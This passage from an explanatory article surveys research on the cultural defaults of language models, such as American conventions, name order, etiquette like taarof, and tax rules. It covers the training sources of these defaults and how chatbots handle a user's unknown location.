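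How much a model presumes also depends on how researchers convey the user's background. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six kinds of cue, including names and direct statements, across seven models. The cues mostly had similar effects, but replies varied enough between them to change some conclusions about bias. A result based only on names may not hold for users who reveal their background another way.

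### Family names first, single names and patronymics

Researchers have studied the order and structure of names much less than their origin. In China, Korea and Hungary the family name comes first, so a letter that begins "Dear Mr Jinping" addresses Xi Jinping by his given name. In Vietnam the family name also comes first, but people use the given name even in formal address, so Nguyen Van Minh is Mr Minh. Many Indonesians have only one name and can't complete a form that requires a surname. Most Icelanders have a patronymic, such as Jónsdóttir ("Jón's daughter"), instead of a family name, and they address each other by first name.

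A model could easily state all this correctly and still write "Dear Ms Jónsdóttir", but there is little published evidence on whether models do. Researchers also tend to assume that the given name comes first. Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted only the first word of each registered or generated name when checking names against the registers. That suits their four languages, but in Hungarian or Chinese it would count family names instead of given names.

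When Rettberg and Wigers submitted their paper, the journal's AI editing tool translated part of a cited researcher's surname, changing "Rafael Pérez y Pérez" to "Rafael Pérez and Pérez". It also Americanised the spelling throughout.

A simple test would be to ask for a formal email to Nguyen Van Minh or Guðrún Jónsdóttir, with and without the country stated, and look at the greeting.

### Manners when no country is given

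Early research on cultural norms relied mostly on opinion surveys. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT models tended to answer like people from Western cultures when the prompt gave no cultural identity, but warned that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves in everyday use.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman et al., 2026) tested models' advice about everyday situations. Its benchmark, CultureLens, contains 9,261 scenarios based on the Cultural Atlas, the Australian broadcaster SBS's guide to the customs of 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the Atlas, Indonesians don't open gifts immediately, so the reference answer for Indonesia is to set the present aside. The scenario doesn't mention Indonesia, so the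 researchers could choose whether to add the country, the true norm or a false one.

The researchers gave the scenarios in English to three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Each model either chose between two answers or wrote its own advice. Two AI judges compared the written advice with the documented norm, and they agreed with human annotators about 86 per cent of the time. The ranges below cover the three models.

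| What the prompt adds to the scenario | Right choice of two | Written advice that fits the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–78% | 40–52% |
| The country | 76–87% | 58–75% |
| The true norm | 86–98% | 76–82% |
| The country and the true norm | 93–98% | 93–96% |
| The country and a false norm | 29–44% | 16–43% |

When the prompt gave no country, the models' written advice fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States better than those of the other countries, by 22 to 26 percentage points. When the prompt named the country, the gap shrank to 7 to 9 points. Roughly two-thirds of the gap therefore came from what the models assumed, and the rest presumably reflects better knowledge of the English-speaking countries.

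The source of the norms may exaggerate the lead. An Australian guide to foreign customs may mention practices that would surprise Australians, such as leaving a present wrapped, more often than habits they share. The 70 countries outside the English-speaking group also include Western ones, so the figure doesn't separate an Anglophone default from a broadly Western one.

Multiple-choice tests hide much of the problem. Naming the country improved written advice by 15 to 23 points but improved the choice between two answers by only 6 to 11, partly because random guessing already gets half of the two-option questions right. A host who asks a chatbot what to do with a present doesn't supply two options, so the lower scores for written advice better reflect ordinary use.

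### Looking inside the models

Arif and colleagues also compared each model's internal activations just before it began its answer, with and without the country named in the prompt. If a model already assumes a country, naming it should change the activations little. In all three models, naming the United States changed them least, and naming other English-speaking countries changed them less than naming most countries did.

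Naming the country also tended to improve the advice more where the change was larger, with correlations across countries of 0.49 to 0.65. Without the five English-speaking countries, the correlations were still 0.40 to 0.59. The evidence suggests that the models start from something close to American norms and move further from them for some countries than for others. But familiarity might explain part of the pattern, because naming a country that appears very often in training text may change the activations less.

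The researchers next tested prompts that state a false norm. If the prompt states that a party is in Indonesia and that people there open gifts immediately, a model will usually advise the host to open the present, even if it would have given the right advice when given only the country. The false statement may erase the model's knowledge of the real norm, or it may merely influence the answer more than that knowledge does.

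To test whether the models still knew the true custom, the researchers kept the answer and the later parts of the prompt from drawing on the words of the false norm. In cases the models had got right when given only the country, this blocking raised the rate at which Llama followed the true custom from 25.5 to 88.9 per cent, and Gemma from 17.6 to 85.7 per cent, which showed that they still had the knowledge. Blocking helped much less in cases they had got wrong.

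A model processes text in successive layers, and the false norm took effect in a few of the middle ones. Blocking it only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 produced 73 per cent of the effect of blocking it everywhere. In Gemma, blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 of 48 produced 86 per cent. Stated norms influenced the answer at the same depth whether they were true or false. Before a model began its answer, a simple statistical test on its activations could predict fairly well whether it would resist a false norm.

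Presentation mattered more than truth. These are the percentages of answers that followed the real custom despite a false statement:

| How the prompt presented the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| As a plain statement | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| As hearsay | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| As a plain statement that the user then doubts | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

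A chatbot that looks up customs on the web is in roughly the position of the first row, because the text it finds comes with an apparent source. An outdated travel guide could therefore make its advice worse than having no guide. Llama and Gemma also resisted false norms less often when the prompt named the country, perhaps because the name made the claim more believable.

Further training on correct advice for each country made the models better at taking the country into account but even more likely to accept false norms. Adding examples that corrected false norms raised the models' resistance to 85 to 92 per cent, and this worked equally well for eight countries left out of the training. However, scores fell by 5 to 7 points when the stated norm was true. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. They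 tested only fairly small models, and larger ones may resist false claims better.

### Taarof

Persian *taarof* is a system of ritual politeness in which people may make offers they don't expect others to accept and refuse things they want. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The passenger is expected to insist on paying. Thanking the driver and leaving without paying would be rude under taarof, even though most standards would consider it polite.

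Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, wrote 450 role-play scenarios set in Iran. Most call for taarof, but in some it would be out of place, such as when a colleague brings a traditional drink for everyone and refusing it could seem disrespectful. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, all of which have since been replaced. They used GPT-4 to score whether each reply met the expectation, and its scores matched a human check on 94 per cent of 50 replies.

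| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models behaved much like the non-Iranians, though each human group had only 11 people. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies polite, but when taarof was called for, only 41.7 per cent of its replies met Iranian expectations. The models did worst with requests and compliments and best with gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also involve refusing at first.

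Prompting in Persian had an unusually large effect. On scenarios that called for taarof, GPT-4o's score rose by 33 points and DeepSeek V3's rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent. In English, removing the words "in Iran" made almost no difference to the larger models' scores. These models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof but seldom used it in English, even when the prompt stated the country. For facts such as dialling codes, stating the country usually works better than relying on the language. Manners may depend more on the language because Persian conversations contain the set phrases of taarof, while English text mostly describes the custom from outside.

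Tipping is a simpler case, since the expected tip is often a percentage. Advice to leave 20 per cent is sensible in New York, generous in Madrid and potentially awkward in Tokyo. If a user asks what to tip on a 60-euro dinner, the currency rules out New York and Tokyo but leaves about twenty countries with different tipping habits. The 2023 ChatGPT example about the couple in Madrid is still one of the few published cases, and tests of current models on tipping are hard to find.

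### Missing facts, wrong assumptions and stereotypes

A model that gives bad advice about customs may lack a fact, assume the wrong place or rely on a stereotype. Naming the place in the prompt distinguishes the first two causes. A model that advises a host to open a birthday present at once, even at a party in Indonesia, probably lacks the fact that the custom there is to wait. If it gives that advice only when the prompt names no country, it has assumed another place.

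Telling a model which country to write about corrects a wrong assumption about place, but it also tends to produce stereotypes. When gpt-4o-mini wrote about Norway, it often named the heroine Freya and surrounded her with towering pines. Rettberg and Wigers note that Freya is a very rare name in Norway today and that such forests don't usually grow beside fjords.

Stereotypes can also concern groups within a country. Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) examined how Gemini, Grok and Claude handle Indian surnames and caste. Grok linked a degrading and illegal form of work, one long imposed on people by caste, to Dalits by name. (Dalits are the communities at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, whom others once called untouchable.)

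Gemini made the opposite mistake. Asked to polish an email from "Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher", it kept the surname and deleted the word "Dalit". In another rewrite, it turned a "Dalit doctor" into a resident who treats marginalised communities. In both cases, Gemini removed a caste identity that the writer had chosen to state, rather than filling in a missing detail with a default.

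## Where the defaults come from

A model can pick up a default from its pretraining text, from the sample replies in instruction tuning or from preference data. Companies seldom publish any of these for their leading models, so much of the evidence comes from open models, especially OLMo 3, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI releases along with the model.

### How much of the training text is American

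Early models learned mostly from English. According to Nayeem and Rafiei, English made up about 93 per cent of the training data for GPT-3 and 90 per cent for Llama 2, although only 50 to 60 per cent of web content is in English. Newer collections of web text cover far more languages but are still mostly English. Two of the largest are FineWeb, which is in English, and its multilingual companion. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports over 15 trillion tokens for FineWeb and over 3 trillion words for the companion. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so FineWeb has about 11 trillion words, more than three times as many as its companion.

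It is harder to tell how much of the English is American, because web pages seldom state where their authors live. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) looked up the servers behind 100,000 pages from each of five collections and found that most were in the United States and most of the rest in other English-speaking countries. This method can overstate the American share, since a Kenyan newspaper, for example, may rent an American server. *AboutMe* (2024) instead collected the places named on the "about" pages of English-language websites. The United States and the United Kingdom came first, followed by India and Canada. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that a significant portion of C4, a widely used collection, came from .gov addresses, which are reserved for the US government. Such pages would give a model many American answers to questions about taxes, voting and public holidays.

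Nayeem and Rafiei counted how often the American and British forms of 1,813 word pairs appeared in six pretraining collections. American forms accounted for 73 to 87 per cent of the spelling counts and 61 to 75 per cent of the vocabulary counts, which covered pairs such as "apartment" and "flat". About two-thirds of native English speakers live in the United States, so these shares are roughly in line with the native-speaking population. They are much too high if the comparison includes the many people in India, Nigeria and elsewhere who learned British forms at school.

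### What frequency can explain

Models may default to American spelling and vocabulary almost entirely because American English is more common in pretraining text. Nayeem and Rafiei built a classifier that labels a text as American or British. It labelled 72 to 80 per cent of the pretraining text American, and a similar share, 66 to 79 per cent, of the answers that ten models gave when the prompt asked only for English.

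Other defaults needn't match the proportions in the text. If 60 per cent of temperatures on the web are in Celsius, a model that always gives the most likely answer will use Celsius every time. But defaults don't always follow the majority either. Web text gives speeds mostly in imperial units, yet the models that Miao and colleagues tested favoured metric units overall. The closest match between counts and behaviour is for Japanese era years, but it rests on only four eras.

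Total counts are also a poor guide because a model learns which words tend to follow a given text. French pages about emergency numbers mostly give 112 or the older French numbers, not 911. If a model learned each language separately, it would answer French questions from French text, however much English text it was also trained on. LocQA found American answers in other languages, which suggests that models carry facts over from English.

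### Whether models work in English internally

Researchers have looked for signs of this in models' middle layers, usually with the *logit lens*. This tool takes the model's final step, which turns internal numbers into words, and applies it to an earlier layer. The result is roughly the word the model would produce if it stopped there. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used the logit lens on Llama 2 as the model translated the French word *fleur* into Chinese. The middle layers gave "flower", and only the last ones gave 花.

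In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2, which its developers trained mainly on English, and for 41 per cent in Aya 23, which covers 23 languages. The English equivalent appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words such as "the".

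The training mix seems to matter. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models working in Japanese:

| Model | Training text | Language in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2 plus further text, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mainly Japanese |

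None of this shows that English causes American defaults. "Flower" means the same in Boston and Beijing, so passing through the English word doesn't change the meaning. It would be a problem if the English phrase "emergency number" led a model to 911. Zhong and colleagues tried a few questions of this kind, such as which month the Japanese school year starts (April). They report that the middle layers leaned towards the culture of the model's internal language, and later layers moved towards the right answer for Japan. This is the most direct evidence of a link, but it comes from a few questions and old models. The school question also named Japan, so it didn't test which country a model assumes when none is given.

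The broader claim has since weakened. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that larger models relied less on English in their middle layers. In January 2026, *LinguaMap* still summarised earlier work as showing an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon, but that September, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) showed that the amount of English detected depends on the tool used. On the same layers of the same models, the plain logit lens found much more English than a corrected version or a method that compares a model's internal activations with typical ones for each language. The English signal was also weaker in more multilingual models. Models evidently share knowledge between languages, but whether the shared form is English remains unsettled.

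### What instruction tuning changes

Pretraining can't fully explain the defaults, because they change afterwards. Mor-Lan and colleagues gave LocQA to base and instruction-tuned versions of the same open models. They list 12 pairs from six families, including Gemma 3, Qwen and OLMo 3. They put three solved examples before each question: the sum of 2 and 2, the largest ocean and the planet closest to the Sun. Those answers are the same everywhere, so the examples showed the format without suggesting a country.

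In every family, the tuned models had a higher global bias than their base versions. Larger models also had a higher global bias than smaller ones, with or without tuning. Tuned models mostly had a lower regional bias, meaning they divided their answers more evenly among the countries that share a language.

Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute both changes to tuned models listing more answers. Suppose a base model answers a question in Spanish about the emergency number with "112", which fits Spain. A tuned model may reply that it depends on the country and give 112 for Spain, 911 for Mexico and the United States, and 133 for the Chilean police. The longer reply covers more Spanish-speaking countries, which lowers regional bias. It also contains the American answer, which raises global bias.

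Instruction tuning could easily teach this habit. Someone who writes or rates a reply without knowing where the user lives has reason to prefer one that covers several countries. This would explain why replies get longer, but not why the extra entry is so often American. The American entries may come from pretraining, where American facts are the most common.

The number of answers per question rose with tuning in all 12 models, and the size of the increase correlated with the rise in global bias at 0.95. Chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few models, since the plausible range for the true correlation is about 0.8 to 0.99. But the models aren't independent, because four are Qwen models, three are Gemma models, and models from one family share much of their training. The evidence is therefore closer to six independent cases than 12.

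Part of the correlation may also come from how it is measured. LocQA's judge checks only for local answers and the American one, so in a language with a single locale, such as Japanese, a second recorded answer could for most questions only be the American one. If the count of answers includes American ones, as its definition suggests, the two quantities would rise together in such languages whatever the cause.

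The link between longer lists and lower regional bias is much weaker. The correlation is 0.47, and with so few pairs the true figure could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.8. Researchers could test both explanations by telling the tuned models to give only one answer and measuring how much of each change remains.

Nayeem and Rafiei measured how much probability five pairs of base and tuned models gave to sentences that differed only in an American or British form. Lists can't affect this measure. All ten models favoured the American version, and in every pair the tuned model favoured it more strongly. The test covered only the form of English, but it suggests that later training can strengthen an American default without making replies longer.

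### Which stage matters more

Other studies differ on whether biases come mainly from pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data between models and examined their cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

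In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile such results. They wrote 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", and gave each to a model 30 times. They then asked for the same choice in 30 everyday settings, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 answered "monarch", a mainly American butterfly, every time when asked directly and 93 per cent of the time in the everyday settings. Asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73 per cent of direct requests but only 13 per cent of those in everyday settings. Vo and colleagues call a bias deep if it persists in everyday settings and shallow if it mostly disappears.

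OLMo 3's developers released the model after each stage of training, so the researchers could follow both kinds. A request counts as biased if the model gave the same answer in more than 65 per cent of the direct attempts.

| After this stage | Deep | Shallow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Preference tuning | about 11–13% | about 34–35% | 46.2% |
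| Reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

Pretraining had set most of the deep biases, and later training added mainly shallow ones. The requests weren't about culture, and only one model could be followed this way. But LocQA uses only one wording for each question in each language, so some of the American answers that appear after tuning might disappear if a user phrased the question differently.

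### Elias in the lighthouse

The names in the previous section, such as Elara and Elias, are the clearest case of a default that frequency doesn't explain. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by sending each of five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times to each of four models: a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

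At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (including keeper, clockmaker and librarian) and one place, the lighthouse. The lighthouse appeared in 51.2 per cent of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The researchers then looked for the words in 2,700 recent novels and in OLMo 3's training data. These are the rates per million words:

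| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Fiction in later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the later training data than in novels or on the web, so that data is their most likely source. The share of stories with any of the 11 words also rises from stage to stage, from 3.0 per cent in the instruction data to 8.0 per cent in the preference data and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data. Still, only about 3,000 of the 79,000 stories in OLMo's later training data contain any of the words, and many of the rest are fan fiction or have adult content.

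Preference training can make a small advantage very large. In the standard formula, the ideal result of such training is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the score that the training gives a reply, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that a lighthouse story and a story about a goblin start out equally likely, that the lighthouse story scores 0.3 higher, and that β is 0.1. The lighthouse story becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other, so an even chance turns into roughly 95 per cent. Actual training only approximates this result, but the formula shows how a mild preference can come to dominate.

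Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving gentle stories about clockmakers as the safe choice. They counted words only in the preferred story of each pair, but preference training depends on how the preferred and rejected stories differ. If the name Elias were equally common in both, the preference data would do little to make the model favour it. Counting words in the rejected stories too would show whether the name is more common in the preferred ones.

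The training data for the other three models is secret. The researchers think all four were probably trained on similar preference data, which would explain why they produce the same story, but they could trace the words only in OLMo's data. The study used only English prompts. It is relevant to cultural defaults because it shows that the setting a model uses most can be neither American nor common anywhere, and can come from a tiny part of its training.

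### Who writes and rates the examples

If small amounts of later training matter so much, the people who write and rate the training data might matter too. Companies seldom reveal where these people live, so the evidence is indirect. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 21 public datasets for instruction tuning, preference training and safety training. American forms were the majority in every dataset, making up 76 per cent of the total and 81 per cent in the preference and safety datasets.

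Those figures don't show that Americans wrote the examples. A contractor in Manila may write American English because she learned it at school or because the company's instructions require it. Much of the data also comes from earlier AI models. Dolly, which employees of the American company Databricks wrote by hand, has the lowest American share, at 65 per cent. A WizardLM dataset made largely with OpenAI's models has the highest, at 90 per cent. Two datasets can't establish a pattern, but a model trained on another model's replies could easily pick up that model's defaults along with its style.

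Raters' instructions may affect a model's defaults more than their nationality does. A rule that rewards complete answers would encourage lists of countries wherever the raters lived. To separate the two effects, a developer could have people in several countries rate the same replies under the same rules, then train a separate model on each group's ratings.

### Models built outside the United States

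For everyday conventions, Chinese and European models mostly have the same defaults as American ones, which suggests that developers' own habits are not the main cause. LocQA tested 32 models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi from China and Mistral from France, and almost all had a clear US bias. The clearest exception was Falcon 3, from Abu Dhabi, whose low score may partly reflect empty replies. In tests by Nayeem and Rafiei, 74 to 75 per cent of encyclopedic answers from DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Small and the British model StableLM 2 leaned American, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for the American models.

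Different developers' models likely share defaults partly because developers everywhere draw on the same English web and often reuse one another's tools. For example, the tokenizer of StableLM 2, a British company's model, splits all the tested American and British words exactly as GPT-4's does. Both tokenizers use slightly fewer pieces for American forms than for British ones, so StableLM 2 started with a small American tilt.

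Surveys of values show a similar pattern. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, asked ten Chinese and ten American models questions about morality and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On one of the two surveys, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers, but the overall lean was about ten times as large as the difference between Chinese and American models. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, also found that two DeepSeek models were closer to American than to Chinese survey answers, whereas OpenAI's older GPT-4 was closer to the Chinese ones when prompted in English.

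In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite, that models reflect the values of the country where they were built. They tested only two models from each country, and their main comparison kept only the statements on which the two groups disagreed. Because it leaves out how often the groups agreed, the comparison can't show that origin matters much overall.

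The survey method is not very reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia. All ten that answered enough questions fell in the half of a well-known map of cultural values that contains most Western countries. But in 42 per cent of cases, a model's answers to one question varied by more than the typical difference between models, and changing the prompt's tone could move a model as far as the distance between two countries. The general Western lean is therefore better established than any ranking of models.

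Political leanings may come more from tuning than from the original training data. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked the base and tuned versions of seven small open models which side had acted more justifiably in disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft. Six of the base models were close to neutral. After tuning, six of the seven had moved in the direction one would expect from their maker's country, though with so few models that count could be chance. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1.

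The base models may have had preferences that the test didn't detect, and a view about a border dispute isn't a convention like a date format. The contrast with LocQA still makes sense, because a Chinese company has commercial and legal reasons to check its model's answers about China but few to check which emergency number it gives in Spanish. When nobody deliberately adjusts a default, it probably comes from the shared training text.

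## When the location is unknown: guess, list or ask

A model can respond in five ways to a question whose answer depends on an unstated location. Suppose a self-employed designer in Leeds asks in English when the tax year ends. The British tax year ends on 5 April.

| Response | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a place silently | "31 December." | She may put income in the wrong tax year, and nothing in the reply warns her |
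| Assume a place and say so | "In the United States, 31 December." | She sees that the answer isn't for her, but has to ask again |
| List several places | "31 December in the US and Canada, 5 April in the UK, 30 June in Australia." | She has to find her own country, and a South African wouldn't find one |
| Give a general answer | "It depends on the country. Many use the calendar year." | She learns nothing she can use |
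| Ask | "Which country do you pay tax in?" | Everyone has to reply first, including Americans, for whom the guess was right |

The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do. If p is the chance that the guess is right, W is the cost of a wrong answer and A is the cost of replying to a question, a silent guess beats asking only when

(1 − p) × W < A

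Suppose a user needs ten seconds to answer a question about their location, and the model would guess it correctly nine times out of ten. Guessing then makes sense if a wrong guess wastes less than 100 seconds of the user's time. A distance in miles meets that condition because anyone can convert it in moments, but a wrong tax deadline doesn't.

Adding "in the United States" takes only four words and lets the reader notice a wrong guess, so a silent guess is hard to justify even where guessing is sensible. Listing answers for several countries works when each answer is short, as with emergency numbers, but five countries' rules on parental leave won't fit on a phone screen. In LocQA, the extra entry was often the American one, whether or not it was useful.

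### Which country's rules chatbots apply

The stakes are higher for questions about law and public services. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a Canadian business magazine's report that accountants were correcting AI tax guidance that applied US rules to Canadians. The study, from Brown University, tested which country's rules models use when a prompt doesn't name a country.

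The researchers wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in matching English and Chinese versions. Four of the seven models were American (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions, giving 2,520 replies in total: with no system prompt, with one that asked for direct and concise help, and with one that demanded a single best answer. A bilingual annotator labelled each reply with the country whose rules it mainly used, without seeing which model had written it.

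These are the percentages for all seven models together:

| Prompt language | System prompt | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries | General answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| English | Direct and concise | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
| English | One answer only | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Chinese | None | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
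| Chinese | Direct and concise | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| Chinese | One answer only | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

The figure of 74.5 per cent comes from tests in which the models were told to commit to one answer. Without that instruction, they used US rules for only about a quarter of the English prompts and mostly compared countries or spoke in general terms. The system prompt therefore matters a great deal in English. A company that tells its chatbot to give one short answer, perhaps because the chatbot speaks its replies aloud, could turn a cautious model into one that usually gives American rules.

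In Chinese, the instruction made little difference. The models already used Chinese rules for half of the prompts without it. The default without the instruction was therefore stronger in Chinese than in English, although it looks weaker in the single-answer figures.

Wang and Suresh report that the language of the prompt moved all seven models in the same direction, though it barely moved one of them. They also recalculated the results with each model left out in turn. The resulting ranges imply that this model was one of the four American ones and that, under the single-answer instruction, it used Chinese rules for just one more prompt out of 60 in Chinese than in English. At least 53 of its 60 Chinese replies were general answers. Evidently a model need not tie the country to the language, although this one avoided doing so by being vague.

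### What the audit leaves open

Few people would type "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" into a chatbot. Real users are more likely to name their city when complaining about unpaid overtime, or to mention an amount in pounds. The prompts also read like encyclopedia titles, which may lead models to survey several countries. In everyday use, models might get more clues about location and give fewer general answers.

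The prompts' wording also gave some hints about location. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One of them includes 行政复议 ("administrative reconsideration"), a procedure that has its own law in mainland China. Some English prompts use American forms, such as "labor unions" and "public transportation". These hints could have strengthened the pattern in both languages.

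One person labelled all the replies. A second annotator relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first in 83 per cent of cases, which is high enough to support differences of 40 or 50 percentage points but not small ones.

Hidden instructions could also influence the models' answers. The researchers reached four of the models through the developers' own services, where a company can add text that outsiders don't see. But such instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the other three models showed the same pattern when the researchers ran them on their own machines, where companies can't add text. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, used Chinese rules for 68 per cent of Chinese prompts and 3 per cent of English ones.

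The labels also merge some of the five responses, which is a more serious gap for anyone choosing between them. A reply that opens with "In the United States" gets the same label as one that refers to the IRS, the American tax agency, without naming the country. No label covers replies that ask where the user lives. LocQA doesn't count such replies separately either, so neither test measures how often models ask.

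### Why language is a poor guide to location

Wang and Suresh point out that immigrants, international students and the children of migrants often write in their most comfortable language, wherever they live. A nurse from Chengdu who works in Toronto may well get China's rules if she asks about parental leave in Chinese, and may get American ones if she asks in English. Without the single-answer instruction, only 10 of the audit's 1,680 replies relied on the rules of a single country other than the United States or China.

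Most of the world's Chinese speakers live in China. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so people who write to those chatbots in Chinese are more likely than other Chinese speakers to live somewhere else. Guessing that a user who writes in Chinese is in China is safer for DeepSeek, which is available there.

When many countries share a language, a model can't tell which country a user is in from the language alone, even if the user has never moved. A question in Spanish about the retirement age could come from any of about 20 countries. Mexico is the best single guess, but it would usually be wrong because most Spanish speakers live elsewhere.

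English speakers in Canada may have particular difficulty noticing a wrong guess. One experiment tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-5.2 and a smaller model, from a Canadian standpoint. It used 72 prompts that named no country and ran each five times, for 360 replies. Most of the prompts concerned institutions, and the replies to these often relied on American laws, agencies and procedures without saying so. Replies to a separate group of prompts about values stressed community and public services, which would sound familiar to Canadians.

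The study suggests that this combination makes users trust the answers more and so miss the foreign rules. That is plausible, but the experiment collected only a chatbot's replies, so it couldn't measure users' trust. The finding that a model can sound Canadian and still cite the wrong tax agency fits separate research reported by The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. In that research, leading models' answers about immigration, national pride and trust in government were closer to Canadian public opinion than to American.

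Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the location when a question depends on a country's rules, or state which country the answer covers. If a chatbot has to answer before it knows the location, they suggest briefly comparing several countries. They acknowledge that repeated questions would be tiresome, especially for newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. They didn't test any of these options with users.

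### What a product can know without asking

The app around a model often has information that the question lacks, and it can pass that on in the system prompt. None of these sources is fully reliable:

| Source | What it can reveal | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The device's language and region settings | The conventions the user has chosen | A phone in Leeds still has its original US settings |
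| Internet (IP) address | Approximate location | A VPN, which routes traffic through another place, makes a Londoner appear to be in Frankfurt |
| Device location | Exact position | A traveller asks about tax at home |
| Saved memories | Details from earlier chats, such as a home city | The user has moved |
| Custom instructions | Anything the user wants every reply to take into account | The user has never filled them in |

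According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's approximate location from the IP address to provide local results. Sharing the device's location is optional and off by default. If ChatGPT's memory includes that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, it may turn a request for nearby restaurants into a search for vegan restaurants in that city. The page describes web searches, however, and a model may answer a question about the tax year from its training without searching.

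Custom instructions are the simplest remedy, because a user can write "I live in New Zealand" once and have it apply to every new conversation. But this helps only people who know about the setting, which Caswell (2026) lists in *3 hidden ChatGPT settings most people never turn on*.

A product can also give the model a convention instead of a location. DuckDuckGo does this in Duck.ai, a service that gives people more private access to other companies' models. It sends the model today's date, the user's time zone and a preferred system of units, which it guesses from the region of the IP address without saving the address or the precise location. Sharing the user's approximate, city-level location is optional and off by default.

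A guess based on the user's region should be enough to choose between miles and kilometres while revealing very little about the user. It isn't always enough to choose holidays or a currency. Spain, Germany and Poland all use metric units and Central European Time, but their public holidays differ and Poland has its own currency. The guess also depends on where users are rather than who they are, so an American student in Paris would presumably get metric units.

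Even when a product knows where the user is, the answer may depend on a different place. A Canadian on holiday in Lisbon needs the Portuguese emergency number but Canadian tax rules. A product that always used the phone's location would get the tax question wrong.

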